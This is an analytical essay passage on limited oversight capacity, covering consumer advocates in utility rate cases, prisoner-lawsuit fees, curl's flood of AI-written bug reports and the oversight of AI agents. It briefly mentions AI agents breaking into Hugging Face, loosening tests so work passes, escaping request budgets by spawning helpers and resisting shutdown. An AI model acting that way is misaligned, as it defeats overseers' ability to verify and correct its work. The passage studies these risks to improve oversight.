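Fremeth and colleagues examined 1,349 major rate reviews of 186 electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. Utilities choose when to file and may wait if they expect a hostile hearing, so a simple comparison of decisions could be misleading. The researchers therefore estimated how likely a utility was to have a review in a given year, then corrected for that choice when estimating the allowed return.

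Utilities in states with an advocate were 14 percentage points less likely to have a review in a given year, compared with an average of about 28% across the whole sample. When they did have one, the allowed return on equity was 0.45 percentage points lower. For the average utility in 2007, with $1.75 billion of equity, that comes to

0.0045 × $1.75 billion ≈ $7.9 million a year

or $6.12 on a household's annual bill. The average advocate's office cost $1–2 million in 2009, so it would pay for itself several times over from the customers' point of view. Much of the gain is a transfer from shareholders, however, and a return set too low could discourage investment that customers need.

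The fall in the number of reviews is harder to interpret. Fremeth and colleagues thought that utilities facing an advocate control their costs more tightly and so need fewer price increases. But a commission can change the allowed return only in a review, and interest rates fell for most of the period after the mid-1980s. A utility that avoided review may therefore have kept an older, higher return for longer.

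A second estimate is much larger but much less reliable. Household rates were lower relative to business rates in states with advocates, by enough to save the average household $42 a year. Most of that money would come from other customers, not from the utility. The estimate also depends on only three states that created advocates between 1990 and 2007, and the researchers urged caution. A policy toolkit from RMI, an American energy research group, still uses it to illustrate what an advocate can save, with a note about its limits.

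In an earlier study using data from the 1980s, Holburn and Spiller argued that advocates listen more to industrial customers than to households and may bring relatively lower industrial rates. Advocates may have changed between the two periods, but the conflicting findings are a good reason not to rely on the $42 figure.

### Which states create advocates

States with advocates may already have been tougher on utilities before creating them. Holburn and Vanden Bergh studied when 46 states adopted advocates between 1970 and 1995, and found that politics mattered more than fuel prices. In an otherwise average state, the chance of creating an advocate in a given year was 2.6%, rising to 10.9% when Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governorship.

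Democrats who expected to lose power were the most likely to create an advocate's office. The yearly chance was about 20% where their hold on government looked weakest and under 1% where it looked strongest. A party that expects to lose power can't count on pressing the commission itself, so it has more reason to leave behind an office that will be hard to abolish. If that was the motive, the offices have lasted as intended, since Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had dismantled one.

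States where industry used a larger share of the electricity were also more likely to create an advocate. Factories had a concentrated interest in cheap power, and households may have gained representation partly because a better-organized group wanted something similar. This fits the earlier observation that diffuse interests do best with an organized ally. However, that ally may later want a say in what the office does.

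Fremeth and colleagues compared each state with itself over time to account for lasting differences between states. They list 16 states that created advocates after 1980, 12 of them by 1984. The comparison therefore depends heavily on a few early years, when voters were angry about their bills and commissioners might have become stricter even without an advocate.

The researchers tried to address this by predicting which states had advocates from whether they had a state ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government. An ombudsman takes no part in rate cases and so should not affect them directly. With this method, the estimated effect rose to 0.83 percentage points. But the researchers expected ombudsmen to predict advocates because both reflect sympathy for consumers, and the same sympathy could also influence the commissioners, which weakens the check.

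Advocates probably lower allowed returns somewhat, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Holburn and Spiller's earlier study also found a reduction, estimated at 0.19 to 0.37 points for the 1980s, although the two studies share authors and some of the same years.

### Florida's Public Counsel

Florida's advocate, the Office of Public Counsel, opened in 1974. One man, Jack Shreve, ran it for more than 25 years, which gave customers something close to the continuous attention that utilities give their own cases. *Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida* (Littlechild, 2006) examines 233 decisions on electricity, gas and telephone revenue from 1976 to 2002. The office often negotiated a settlement with the utility, and the state utility commission almost always accepted it.

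| | Public Counsel settled | No such settlement |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviews of a utility's earnings** | 29 | 64 |
| Average rate cut | $49.6 million | $6.7 million |
| **Utility requests for an increase** | 6 | 76 |
| Average share of the request allowed | 35% | 52% |

The 29 settlements made up 77% of the value of all cuts from earnings reviews. This doesn't show that the office caused cuts seven times as large, because with about 15 employees it had reason to concentrate on the biggest cases, and it preferred to be associated with good news. The commission could also make large cuts without a settlement. In a 1988 case against the telephone company Southern Bell, the commission ordered the largest reduction in its history up to that time after the office tried and failed to settle.

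Even so, Littlechild's *The Bird in Hand* (2007) found that many of Florida's major electricity disputes over the previous two decades had ended in settlements, notably with the Public Counsel. These settlements are evidence that a small office can matter if it stays for decades and chooses its cases well.

A utility can settle without the consumer advocate, as Florida Power & Light did in August 2025 when it reached an agreement with industrial power users, retailers, Walmart, electric-vehicle charging companies and others. The Public Counsel and several consumer and community groups refused to sign and offered their own settlement, which the commission's chairman dismissed, according to WUWF's *'Counter proposal' nixed in FPL rate case* (2025). Opponents called the agreement's 10.95% target for return on equity excessive, according to Central Florida Public Media's *PSC OKs FPL deal that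 increases base rate in parts of Florida* (2025). Some commissioners regretted that the Public Counsel was not part of the deal, but all of them voted for it.

A settlement can also weaken the commission's duty to answer evidence. The opponents used 70 pages of a brief to attack the method the company first used to justify new solar and battery projects. The commission replied that it did not need to address the criticism because the settlement did not rely on that method. Under a 2023 ruling by the state's supreme court, the commission must discuss a settlement's major elements but does not have to resolve every issue separately. In April 2026 it rejected most of the opponents' request to reconsider, though it corrected a statement that nobody had submitted testimony on the company's energy-efficiency record.

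The opponents may have helped reduce the increase. The Public Counsel had estimated that the company's first proposal would cost customers $9.8 billion over four years, and the final figure was about 30% lower. Nobody can say how much of that reduction the company offered because it expected a fight. Meszaros (2026) reported in November, in *Florida consumer advocate challenges FPL's historic $7 billion rate hike*, that the office had taken the case to the Florida Supreme Court. The office says that business interests protected themselves and left households and small firms with higher bills.

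### Small budgets and divided clients

In the early 2000s the Public Counsel had less than one-twentieth of the commission's staff and about one-tenth of its budget. The work has since spread beyond rate cases. Advocates surveyed by Katz and Schneider (2023) said that working groups, task forces, legislative hearings and press conferences were essential to doing the job well. A utility can send a different specialist to each, while an advocate's office with a dozen employees has to skip some.

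Customers also disagree with one another. If the utility's total revenue stays the same, a lower rate for households means a higher one for someone else, so an office that represents every class has to decide which customers to favor. Of the 31 advocates that Holburn and Vanden Bergh studied, 16 represented all customers, including industry, and the other 15 represented only households or households and commercial customers. The conflict is growing as very large users join the grid. A 2026 Florida law states that such customers impose a "disproportionate risk" on everyone else, according to the Florida Public Service Commission's *Petition for a limited proceeding to approve large load tariff* (2026).

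Where there is no public advocate, the best-organized customers tend to speak for the rest. Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016) found that large industrial and commercial groups dominated consumer representation in the province, which had no such office.

The people who appoint an advocate can also weaken it. A Florida legislative committee chooses the Public Counsel and decides every year whether to renew the appointment. Integrity Florida (2020), a report on utilities' political influence, quoted a former legislator who called both the commission and the legislature "bought and paid for by the utilities of Florida." If that is even partly true, a utility could capture the advocate through the committee without approaching the office. The office's fight against the state's largest utility is some evidence that this has not happened.

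In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a stronger arrangement they called tripartism. The law would give a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same standing as the regulator to enforce the law in court. A regulator tempted to go easy on a firm would know that the group could see the deal and act on it. Because a firm might then try to capture the group, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

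A third-party group can spoil a good bargain, such as one in which a regulator overlooks a paperwork offense in return for safety measures the law doesn't require. The group may also care more about publicity than about the outcome. These drawbacks seem smaller where the regulator and the firm have worked together for years and the public has no other way to learn what they agreed.

American utility advocates have much of what Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. They see the filings and can appeal, but Florida's advocate could not stop a utility from settling without it. Most also have no rival with the same rights. NCEP counted seven states with more than one advocate, such as Illinois, where the attorney general and a nonprofit both represent customers. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had far less, because their access depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

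### AI as an attention multiplier

If reading exhausts a small office's staff, AI could do some of it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes this for Congress, whose members and staff have far less time for any one rule than the agency that wrote it. The paper calls AI an "attention multiplier" for legislators.

In Caputo's design, a database would hold every major rule and its supporting record. A legislator's staff could ask the system which assumptions drive a cost estimate, what alternatives the agency considered, or which words in the statute the agency relied on. The system could show that a rule's benefits exceed its costs only at a certain discount rate, and recalculate the result at another. It would also learn what each member cares about and flag relevant rules early, so Congress would depend less on lobbyists and other interest groups to warn it about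 rules. Caputo suggested that Congress's support agencies, such as GAO, could run the system.

He acknowledged that AI cannot make legislators want to oversee an agency, and some prefer to let the agency take the blame. A consumer advocate may therefore be a better first user than Congress. Its staff already want to find the weak assumption among 862 exhibits, and they can present their findings to a commission that must give reasons for its decisions.

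This is still a proposal, and it has predictable problems. A utility can use AI to write more exhibits as easily as an advocate can use it to read them. Staff who find the system usually right may stop checking it, as people who monitor other automated systems do. Caputo also warned that the software's supplier could gain power over the offices that depend on it, and recommended rights to audit the system and switch suppliers. An advocate should be especially careful if the supplier also works for the utilities.

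Caputo would offer similar help to the public through an assistant that explains a proposed rule, answers questions about a person's situation, and helps turn a complaint into an argument the agency must address. Wealthy participants would have better AI, but he thought ordinary people might still gain more because they start with so little.

Most households would stay out of a rate case even if reading the filings cost them less. With $30 a year at stake and a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome, a household could expect to lose money even on an AI agent that charged one cent. An office acting for a million households has $30 million a year at stake, so raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth $300,000 a year.

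### A representative for every household

Some people hope that AI agents will let households act together without an advocate's office. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make it much cheaper to search, negotiate and write contracts. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could reach an efficient result by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing and their rights were clear. Agents could also make it cheaper to find out what people want, verify who they are and enforce what they agree. Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems, including congestion and prices that are harder to compare, and consider the overall effect on welfare an open question.

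In a rate case, a million agents might learn their owners' preferences, agree on a position and hire one expert. That would remove the cost of organizing, but households would still be tempted to let others pay. An agent that faithfully served one household might advise it not to contribute. The agents could sign pledges that take effect only if enough others sign, which would protect each household from paying for a failed campaign. But each household would still do best if enough others signed without it.

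A broader objection is that companies and governments will have AI representatives too. Today a citizen with a good lawyer can sometimes outthink a large company, because both sides rely on human minds. If both rely on AI, the company can buy a stronger model and run it for longer. Giving everyone equally capable models would not fully solve this, because a company's agents share one goal and can pass information freely among themselves, while agents for a million households each have separate instructions and must negotiate before they can act.

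Supporters of personal representatives reply that agents could coordinate much better than human negotiators, at least when their owners want similar things. One proposal is a government-run assembly in which each citizen has an equally powerful agent and fixed rules govern the debate. That might work, but households would then depend on a public institution to keep the agents equal and the rules fair, rather than managing on their own. Nobody has tested either side's claims in anything like a rate case.

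Equipping an existing advocate with AI is a more modest option and avoids much of the coordination problem, because the office already has one legal team, one budget and the right to be heard. The office would still have to choose among clients who want different things. In Florida, a clean-energy group signed the settlement that the Public Counsel opposed, and the office could not have learned from more computing power whether its customers preferred more solar power or a lower bill.

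## Fees and limits on filings: US prisoner lawsuits and curl's bug reports

A consumer advocate adds attention on the overseer's side, and another approach is to reduce what reaches the overseer. If a submission takes its sender almost no effort but takes the recipient hours, the recipient can charge for it, require extra steps before filing, or limit how many each sender may file. In 1996 the US Congress imposed fees and extra steps on prisoners who sue. Since 2025 the volunteers behind curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, have tried several other ways to control a flood of AI-written bug reports.

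### The Prison Litigation Reform Act

Prisoners filed nearly 40,000 civil lawsuits in federal court in 1995, or 19% of all federal civil suits (Schlanger, *Inmate Litigation*, 2003). They succeeded in fewer than 15% of their suits. State officials, the most frequent defendants, campaigned for limits, and Congress passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act in 1996. Supporters of the law argued that frivolous suits kept good ones from getting enough attention (JD Supra, *Twenty Years After Reform*).

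People who can't afford a federal court's filing fee can ask to sue without paying it. The Prison Litigation Reform Act (PLRA) took this option away from prisoners, although they can pay in installments. The fee was $350 when Schlanger (2015) reviewed the Act's effects in *Trends in Prisoner Litigation, as the PLRA Enters Adulthood*.

Prisoners must also "exhaust" the prison's internal complaint procedure before they sue, and courts dismiss the case if the prisoner gets a step wrong. Under the "three strikes" rule, a prisoner loses the right to pay the filing fee in installments after courts have dismissed three of their suits or appeals as frivolous, malicious or legally insufficient. The rule doesn't apply to a prisoner in imminent danger of serious physical injury. Other provisions limit damages and the fees that winning lawyers can collect.

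The number of prisoner lawsuits fell by a third within two years, according to *Prison and Jail Civil Rights/Conditions Cases* (Schlanger, 2021), which slightly revised the earlier data. Lawsuits counted as successful include those settled and those voluntarily dismissed, which often means they were settled too.

| Fiscal year | Lawsuits filed | Lawsuits per 1,000 prisoners | Prisoners' success rate |
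|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 39,053 | 24.5 | 13.8% |
| 1997 | 26,095 | 15.0 | 13.3% |
| 2006 | 22,464 | 10.0 | 9.1% |
| 2012 | 22,636 | 10.1 | 11.1% |
| 2018 | 25,533 | 12.1 | 14.6% |

### Did the limits remove weak claims?

Prisoners' success rate fell after the Act, though it should have risen if the Act had mainly kept out weak claims. In 1995 prisoners had some success in about 5,400 of 38,900 judgments, or 14%. By 2012 the number of successes had fallen to about 2,500 of 22,300 judgments, or 11.1%, even though the number of prisoners had grown by 40%. The rate would have stayed near 14% if the Act had removed cases at random, and would have risen to 24% if it had removed only losing ones.

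The limits therefore seem to have stopped many sound claims or made them harder to win. The success rate later recovered, but only to about its level before the Act, staying between 12.6% and 14.7% from 2013 to 2020.

A success rate is an imperfect measure of merit, because a prisoner with a good claim can lose over a mistake in the complaint procedure. The share of cases in which the prisoner had no lawyer also rose after the Act limited lawyers' fees, from 83% of cases that ended in 1996 to 96% in 2000. The success rate began to fall before the Act, after peaking at 16.8% in 1992, but Schlanger thought it nearly certain that the Act caused at least part of the decline.

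The national figures also combine states with very different trends. From 1995 to 2018 the filing rate fell from 101.9 to 8.8 per 1,000 prisoners in Iowa, but rose from 21.7 to 38.5 in Illinois. The federal rules were the same in both, so local conditions must matter a great deal.

A fee deters sound claims partly because prisoners usually stand to win little money. When prisoners won damages in court in 2012, the median award was $4,185. An 11% chance of winning that amount is worth about $460, and a $350 fee uses up most of it.

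The exhaustion rule has a different drawback. It sensibly gives a prison the chance to correct a problem without a lawsuit, but it also lets the prison run the procedure that decides who can reach a judge, even though a lawsuit is one of the few ways prisoners can alert outsiders to problems in the prison.

### Paying for bug reports

Nearly every phone, car and game console contains curl, and a flaw in it could endanger many of them at once. Its security team had only seven members in 2025. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, works on it full time, but some of the others may have only three hours a week for it.

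*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) states that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. By early July, about one in 20 of that year's reports were genuine vulnerabilities, compared with about one in six in the past. If three people spend an hour each on every report, the team spends 18 hours per genuine vulnerability when one report in six is valid, and 60 hours when one in 20 is.

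Some false reports were convincing enough to need careful checking. One described an attack in detail and included output from a debugging tool, but the output was fake and the function it cited as the cause did not exist in curl.

The project had offered rewards since 2019, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg reported that by the end it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. Someone with a 5% chance of that reward could expect about $57 from a report that took a few minutes to produce with a chatbot.

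Stenberg first tried to discourage careless reporters without ending the rewards. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, though not well enough. The project ended its rewards on January 31, 2026.

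### Better reports and more work

A few days later, Stenberg said early data suggested the change might make little difference. By April the false reports had almost disappeared. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), nearly all the reporters used AI, 15–16% of reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities, and many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

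Ending the rewards may have discouraged some careless reporters, but better AI tools probably explain most of the improvement. People on many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Curl had also switched reporting websites twice in two months, which makes the effect of ending the rewards harder to isolate.

The better reports created more work. In mid-2025, the team received two reports a week and 5% were valid, which meant one genuine vulnerability every ten weeks. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by May 2026 the team was receiving more than one report a day. At 15% valid, that meant at least one genuine vulnerability every week. For each one, somebody has to write a fix, work out which versions have the flaw, and publish an explanation. Stenberg was already working more than ever, and his wife had begun to worry about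 his hours.

In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, except from customers with paid support contracts. One person emailed a report anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), he called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, worked on neglected features, and heard of no emergencies. Nobody bought a support contract to get around the closure, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried.

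Closing risks delaying urgent reports along with trivial ones. On September 15 a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl in years, and the team confirmed it within hours. If the report had arrived on July 2, the team might not have read it for a month.

Since October 26, the maintainers have required people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only serious flaws stay private, and Stenberg estimated that more than 90% of earlier reports fell below that level. Attackers will learn about minor flaws slightly sooner, but Stenberg accepted this because the maintainers were close to their limit.

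Public handling doesn't reduce the number of reports. In November Anthropic's automated scanner, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. He added the reports to the public tracker over several days to spare his colleagues. By then the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as it had paid rewards for in nearly seven years.

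### Lawsuits without lawyers

Federal courts may be facing a similar increase from people who use AI to write their own lawsuits. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those of prisoners. People without lawyers had long brought about 11% of these cases, but their share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a nearly identical rise across about 2.8 million filings that persisted after adjusting for earlier trends.

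Neither comparison proves that AI caused the increase. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, who noted that consumer debt and defaults had also risen. Economic hardship could well explain some of the recent growth, especially in foreclosure and consumer-credit cases. Filings by people without lawyers grew by nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, around the time of the Great Recession. But the number of these filings in 2025 was nearly double the average before AI, a much larger rise, so AI is probably a substantial cause.

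The increase came despite a $405 filing fee, as The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* points out. This may be partly because the fee was never the main cost of suing. Suppose a complaint takes 30 hours to write and the writer values an hour at $20. With the fee, the total cost is $1,005. If AI cuts the writing to three hours, the total falls to $465. To bring it back to $1,005, the court would have to raise its fee to $945, which would shut out people who still write their own complaints.

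A filing fee also does little to limit motions after a case begins, because the plaintiff pays it only once. Shah and Levy found that cases without lawyers had become "heavier", with more motions in each, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), a lawyer who had worked for a Minneapolis defense firm described the same change and said the filings looked increasingly professional but were still legally unsound.

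The same lawyer pointed out that many of these people represent themselves because they have no other choice. AI can help someone with a good claim explain it well enough to get a hearing. A court that tried to exclude every AI-assisted complaint would exclude those claims too.

Judges have called the trend an "existential threat" to the federal courts while acknowledging that AI could widen access to justice, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*. Courts have few ways to reduce the number of filings. They can't close for a month as curl did, and *Pro Se Automation* notes that no influx of new judges is coming. Some judges require people to disclose their use of AI, and courts can fine those who cite invented cases. Disclosure rules are weaker than fines if litigants behave like curl's reporters, who soon stopped admitting that they used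 AI. Courts can also order a habitual filer to get permission before suing again, but this doesn't stop thousands of people from suing once each.

### What a $50 fee deters

Suppose a city planning office charges $50 for each objection to a building project. A resident has $150 at stake and a 30% chance of persuading the office. Her objection is worth 30% of $150, or $45, which is less than the fee, so she doesn't file it. A rival developer has $1 million at stake and a weak objection with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. That objection is worth $1,000 to the company, so it pays the $50 and files.

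The fee has kept out the resident's objection, which was 300 times as likely to succeed as the company's. To deter the company, the office would have to charge more than $1,000, which almost no resident would pay. A waiver for poor residents would help only some people, since many who can afford $50 still won't spend it on an objection with an expected value of $45.

A fee is better at deterring bulk senders who gain little from each message. The teenager who sent the FCC 7.7 million comments would have owed $385 million at $50 per comment, and $77,000 even at one cent.

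Fees can also pay for oversight. If each objection takes the planning office an hour of staff time, and an hour costs $50, the fees from 1,000 objections cover the cost of reviewing them all. This works only if the office can hire reviewers quickly. Stenberg wanted companies to fund more curl developers, but thought it was already a little late for that to relieve the pressure in the short term.

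### Deposits, caps and request budgets

A recipient can also refund the payment when a submission is valid, limit how many submissions it accepts, or allow an AI agent a fixed number of requests. These methods differ in how much the recipient has to know about the sender.

| Method | Does the recipient need to know who the sender is? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | No, unless some people get a waiver | Wealthy senders can pay it |
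| Refundable deposit | Only well enough to return the money | It does not limit valid submissions |
| Cap on all submissions | No | One sender can take most of the places |
| Cap per sender | Yes | Senders can use several names |
| Request budget for an agent | Yes, including who owns the agent | Agents can act through helpers |

A refundable deposit is fairer to the resident in the example. She has a 70% chance of losing her $50, so filing costs her $35 on average. Her objection is worth $45 to her, so she now has reason to file it if she can spare the $50 while she waits, and the company still files too.

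Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl bug reports in 2025, but he thought it a hostile way for an open project to treat people, and neither curl nor the website that handled its reports had a way to collect it. The fee might not have deterred many people while reports could still earn rewards. With a $50 deposit, a reporter with a 5% chance of success would have lost $47.50 of it on average, less than the expected reward of $57.

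A deposit also makes every rejection a dispute about money. If Anthropic had paid $50 for each of its 45 reports, it would have lost $2,000 if only confirmed vulnerabilities earned refunds, but only $200 if ordinary bugs did too. Either sum would be trivial to Anthropic, and a deposit would have done little about curl's main problem in 2026, which was too many useful reports.

A cap controls the recipient's workload directly. An office that can review 20 objections a month can accept 20, without guessing what fee would deter the rest. But if one sender submits 180 objections and 20 other people submit one each, a random draw for the 20 places will select only about two of those 20 people. A limit of one objection per sender would let in all 20 of their objections, plus one from the bulk sender.

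The limit per sender works only if people can't easily change identities. A banned curl reporter could start again under a new name, but a prisoner with three strikes can't, because prisons know who their inmates are. Public agencies can check identities, but as with comments on proposed rules, the checks may discourage people with small stakes. The limit can also exclude useful work, since a limit of five reports would have kept out most of the 41 real problems Anthropic's scanner found.

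An AI agent's owner can limit its requests to the number there is time to review. An engineer who has 30 minutes a day and needs three minutes for a careful decision can allow ten requests a day. If two agents work for her, they should share the ten. Otherwise each new agent adds to her workload, and an agent that can start helpers can raise its own limit.

This is fairly easy to enforce inside one company, because the company issues the agents' accounts and can require every request to name the person and task it serves. It is much harder for outside recipients such as curl's maintainers, who see only an account name and can't tell whether ten accounts belong to ten researchers or to one person running ten agents.

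The owner also has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. If the agent may then act without approval, it can escape oversight by asking trivial questions early in the day. It is safer to require the agent to leave the remaining actions until the next day. The agent should also combine related questions into one request.

Warnings of serious danger should not count against the budget, or an agent might save its last request for its own task instead of reporting a problem. Prisoners in imminent danger get a similar exception, and curl keeps a private channel for serious flaws. But people exaggerate to qualify. When curl paid the most for critical flaws, Stenberg complained that reporters labeled everything critical. The engineer could limit this by checking a sample of the warnings and reducing the ordinary budget of any agent that often raises false ones.

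## How an AI agent differs from an interest group

An overseer is better placed to deal with an AI agent than with a lobby in several ways, and worse placed in a few. For example, an engineer who limits her AI agent to ten requests a day can also rewrite its instructions, replace it with another model or switch it off, while no regulator has that kind of power over an industry.

### Where the comparison fails

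An interest group brings its own aims to the regulator, whereas an AI agent gets its task from a user and its general behavior from the company that trained the model. An overseer who dislikes what the agent is doing can therefore often change the agent instead of arguing with it.

However, most overseers can change only part of it. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) describes three levels of control. The vendor trains the model, the organization that buys it writes prompts and designs workflows, and the organization's staff ask questions and judge the answers. Park calls this "stacked delegation" because the organization hands judgment to a system whose limits another company sets.

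Park tested the effect on 20 decisions with two options each. One open model, Meta's Llama, was available in versions from before and after the training that vendors use to make models safe and honest. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The commercial models were at least as rigid. Some rigidity is desirable, since a model that any customer could persuade to do anything would be dangerous. But the person responsible for an agent's work often cannot retrain it.

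Olson's free-rider explanation of why the public stays passive doesn't apply to an engineer in charge of one agent, because nobody else will do her checking for her. She needs checks that take less time and attention rather than a way to organize with others.

An agent also has no votes, campaign money or well-paid jobs to offer, which rules out the most familiar route to regulatory capture.

Finally, the agent often works towards what its overseer wants. A company that lobbies for a looser pollution limit disagrees with the regulator about what the limit should be, whereas a coding agent and its engineer are usually both trying to produce a working program. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions. It predicts that this will change as agents begin to deal with other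 agents that serve different people.

Even without a hidden agenda, an agent can misread what its overseer wants. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that employees absorb many of an organization's purposes through training and conversation, and that a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. For an AI agent, someone has to write those reasons down beforehand so that the agent can follow them and the overseer can later inspect them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on tasks OpenAI had set, so an agent can behave unacceptably even when its task comes from its overseer.

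### Where the comparison holds

An AI agent supplies most of the information its overseer uses to judge it. It writes the code, summarizes the changes and reports whether the tests passed. EPA officials heard mostly from industry about air-toxics rules, but they also heard from others, while an engineer overseeing an agent may hear only from the agent.

The agent's useful work also gives the overseer a reason to approve its requests. Refusing one delays a project she wants to finish, and a developer doesn't need a bribe to accept a change she asked for. If she refuses, the agent can try again with little effort, whereas even a well-funded lobby can't keep trying indefinitely.

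None of this requires the agent to oppose its overseer. Their relationship is more like that of a well-informed subordinate and a busy manager than that of an industry and its regulator.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled that relationship in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager can have formal authority without real authority if only the subordinate knows enough to choose.

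In their model, a principal (the manager) and an agent (the subordinate) choose among several projects that look identical at first. At least one would do harm, so choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Both try to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e.

If the principal learns the answer, she picks the project that is best for her, worth B. If only the agent learns it, the agent proposes the project that is best for the agent. On average this is worth a share α of B to the principal, so α measures how far their interests agree. She accepts the proposal because her alternative is to do nothing. If neither learns anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

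E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her own investigation. The agent's proposal decides the matter with probability (1 − E) × e, even though she could overrule it at any time.

Suppose an engineer's AI agents work on tasks worth up to $1,000 each. They find a solution 90% of the time, and on average those solutions are worth 80% as much as the best one. The engineer has time to investigate seven tasks a day, and she always finds the best solution to the ones she investigates.

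| Tasks per day | Share she investigates | Share decided by an agent's proposal | Average value per task | Total value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 27% | $916 | $9,160 |
| 100 | 7% | 84% | $740 | $73,960 |

With 100 tasks, the overseer loses control of most decisions but gets eight times as much done. Deferring to the agent also makes sense if investigating a task takes $300 of her time. Accepting a proposal unread gives her $720 on average (counting the 10% of tasks on which the agent finds nothing), so investigating would gain her only $280 more.

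If the agents' solutions were worth only 30% of the best one, investigating would gain her $730 and would usually be worth the time. Even then, she would accept any solution she couldn't investigate, because $270 is better than nothing. Park applies the same reasoning to AI that advises managers, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the choice can gain real authority while managers keep the right to sign off.

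Rare disasters change the result. Aghion and Tirole mostly assume that a project the agent likes never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. But if one proposal in 1,000 does $1 million of damage, the average loss is $1,000 per proposal. That is more than a typical proposal is worth, so the engineer should reject everything she hasn't checked.

But she may not know this. If she investigates seven randomly chosen proposals a day, she will find a disastrous one about every 143 working days, and in that time about a dozen other disastrous ones will go through unread. Obvious damage will alert her much sooner than her checks do, but if the damage is hidden, she will probably go on approving proposals.

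The model distinguishes hard information, which the principal can verify immediately and without effort, from soft information, which she can only take as a suggestion. Hard information offers a partial remedy. If one of the projects the agent might propose is harmful, a principal who has investigated nothing can still refuse to approve until the agent proves that its proposal is not the harmful one. In software, a computer-checked proof is close to hard information, while the agent's assurance that "this change is safe" is soft. A passing test is somewhere in between, because the agent may have loosened the test.

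Aghion and Tirole also found that principals investigate less when a decision is urgent, because every hour of checking postpones the benefit. An AI agent creates some of that urgency when it stops work until someone approves its request.

Another of their results probably doesn't carry over to AI agents. Human subordinates put less effort into finding good projects if they expect the boss to overrule them. A boss who is too busy to interfere therefore gets more initiative from her staff, and in the model the best-run firm always gives its managers slightly too much to supervise. There is no obvious reason why an AI agent would put in less effort because a person might reject its proposal, so an engineer can check as much of its work as she has time for without reducing that effort.

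### Pay, monitoring and sanctions

Besides approving individual decisions, employers pay for good results, monitor the work and punish misconduct. Kolt (2026) argued in *Governing AI Agents* that all three methods work less well on AI agents.

A bonus works because the employee wants money, and an AI agent doesn't want money by default. Developers could perhaps train an agent to value its own wealth, but that would create the conflict of interest that bonuses are meant to reduce. Fines, prison and disgrace fail for the same reason. An agent trained to value its freedom might respond to the threat of losing it, but might also resist being shut down. A business can still dismiss an agent by switching it off, though this can be expensive once the business depends on it.

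Kolt added that pay often addresses the wrong problem, because many AI agents fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of an office vending machine that Anthropic had Claude manage. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and a share of the profits would not have made it better at running the business. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

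That argument fits the vending machine better than the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents were highly competent, and their training had sometimes rewarded unintended shortcuts. Reward during training is the closest thing an AI agent has to wages. It shapes the agent before anyone gives it a job, and a badly designed reward can cause the same trouble as a badly designed bonus.

Monitoring is difficult for different reasons. Agents work too fast, and in too many copies, for people to follow, and some of their tasks, such as running an online shop, involve decisions that nobody can easily grade at the time. Kolt nevertheless noted that agents are easier to monitor than employees in some ways. Developers can read an agent's written reasoning, test the agent in staged situations that would be impossible with staff, and make it record everything it does. The written reasoning may not reflect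 what produces the agent's actions, so the record of actions is safer evidence.

Fines and bad publicity can still influence the companies that build and use agents. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to train it better and watch it more closely, even though a fine doesn't deter the agent itself.

### Giving someone else the job of checking

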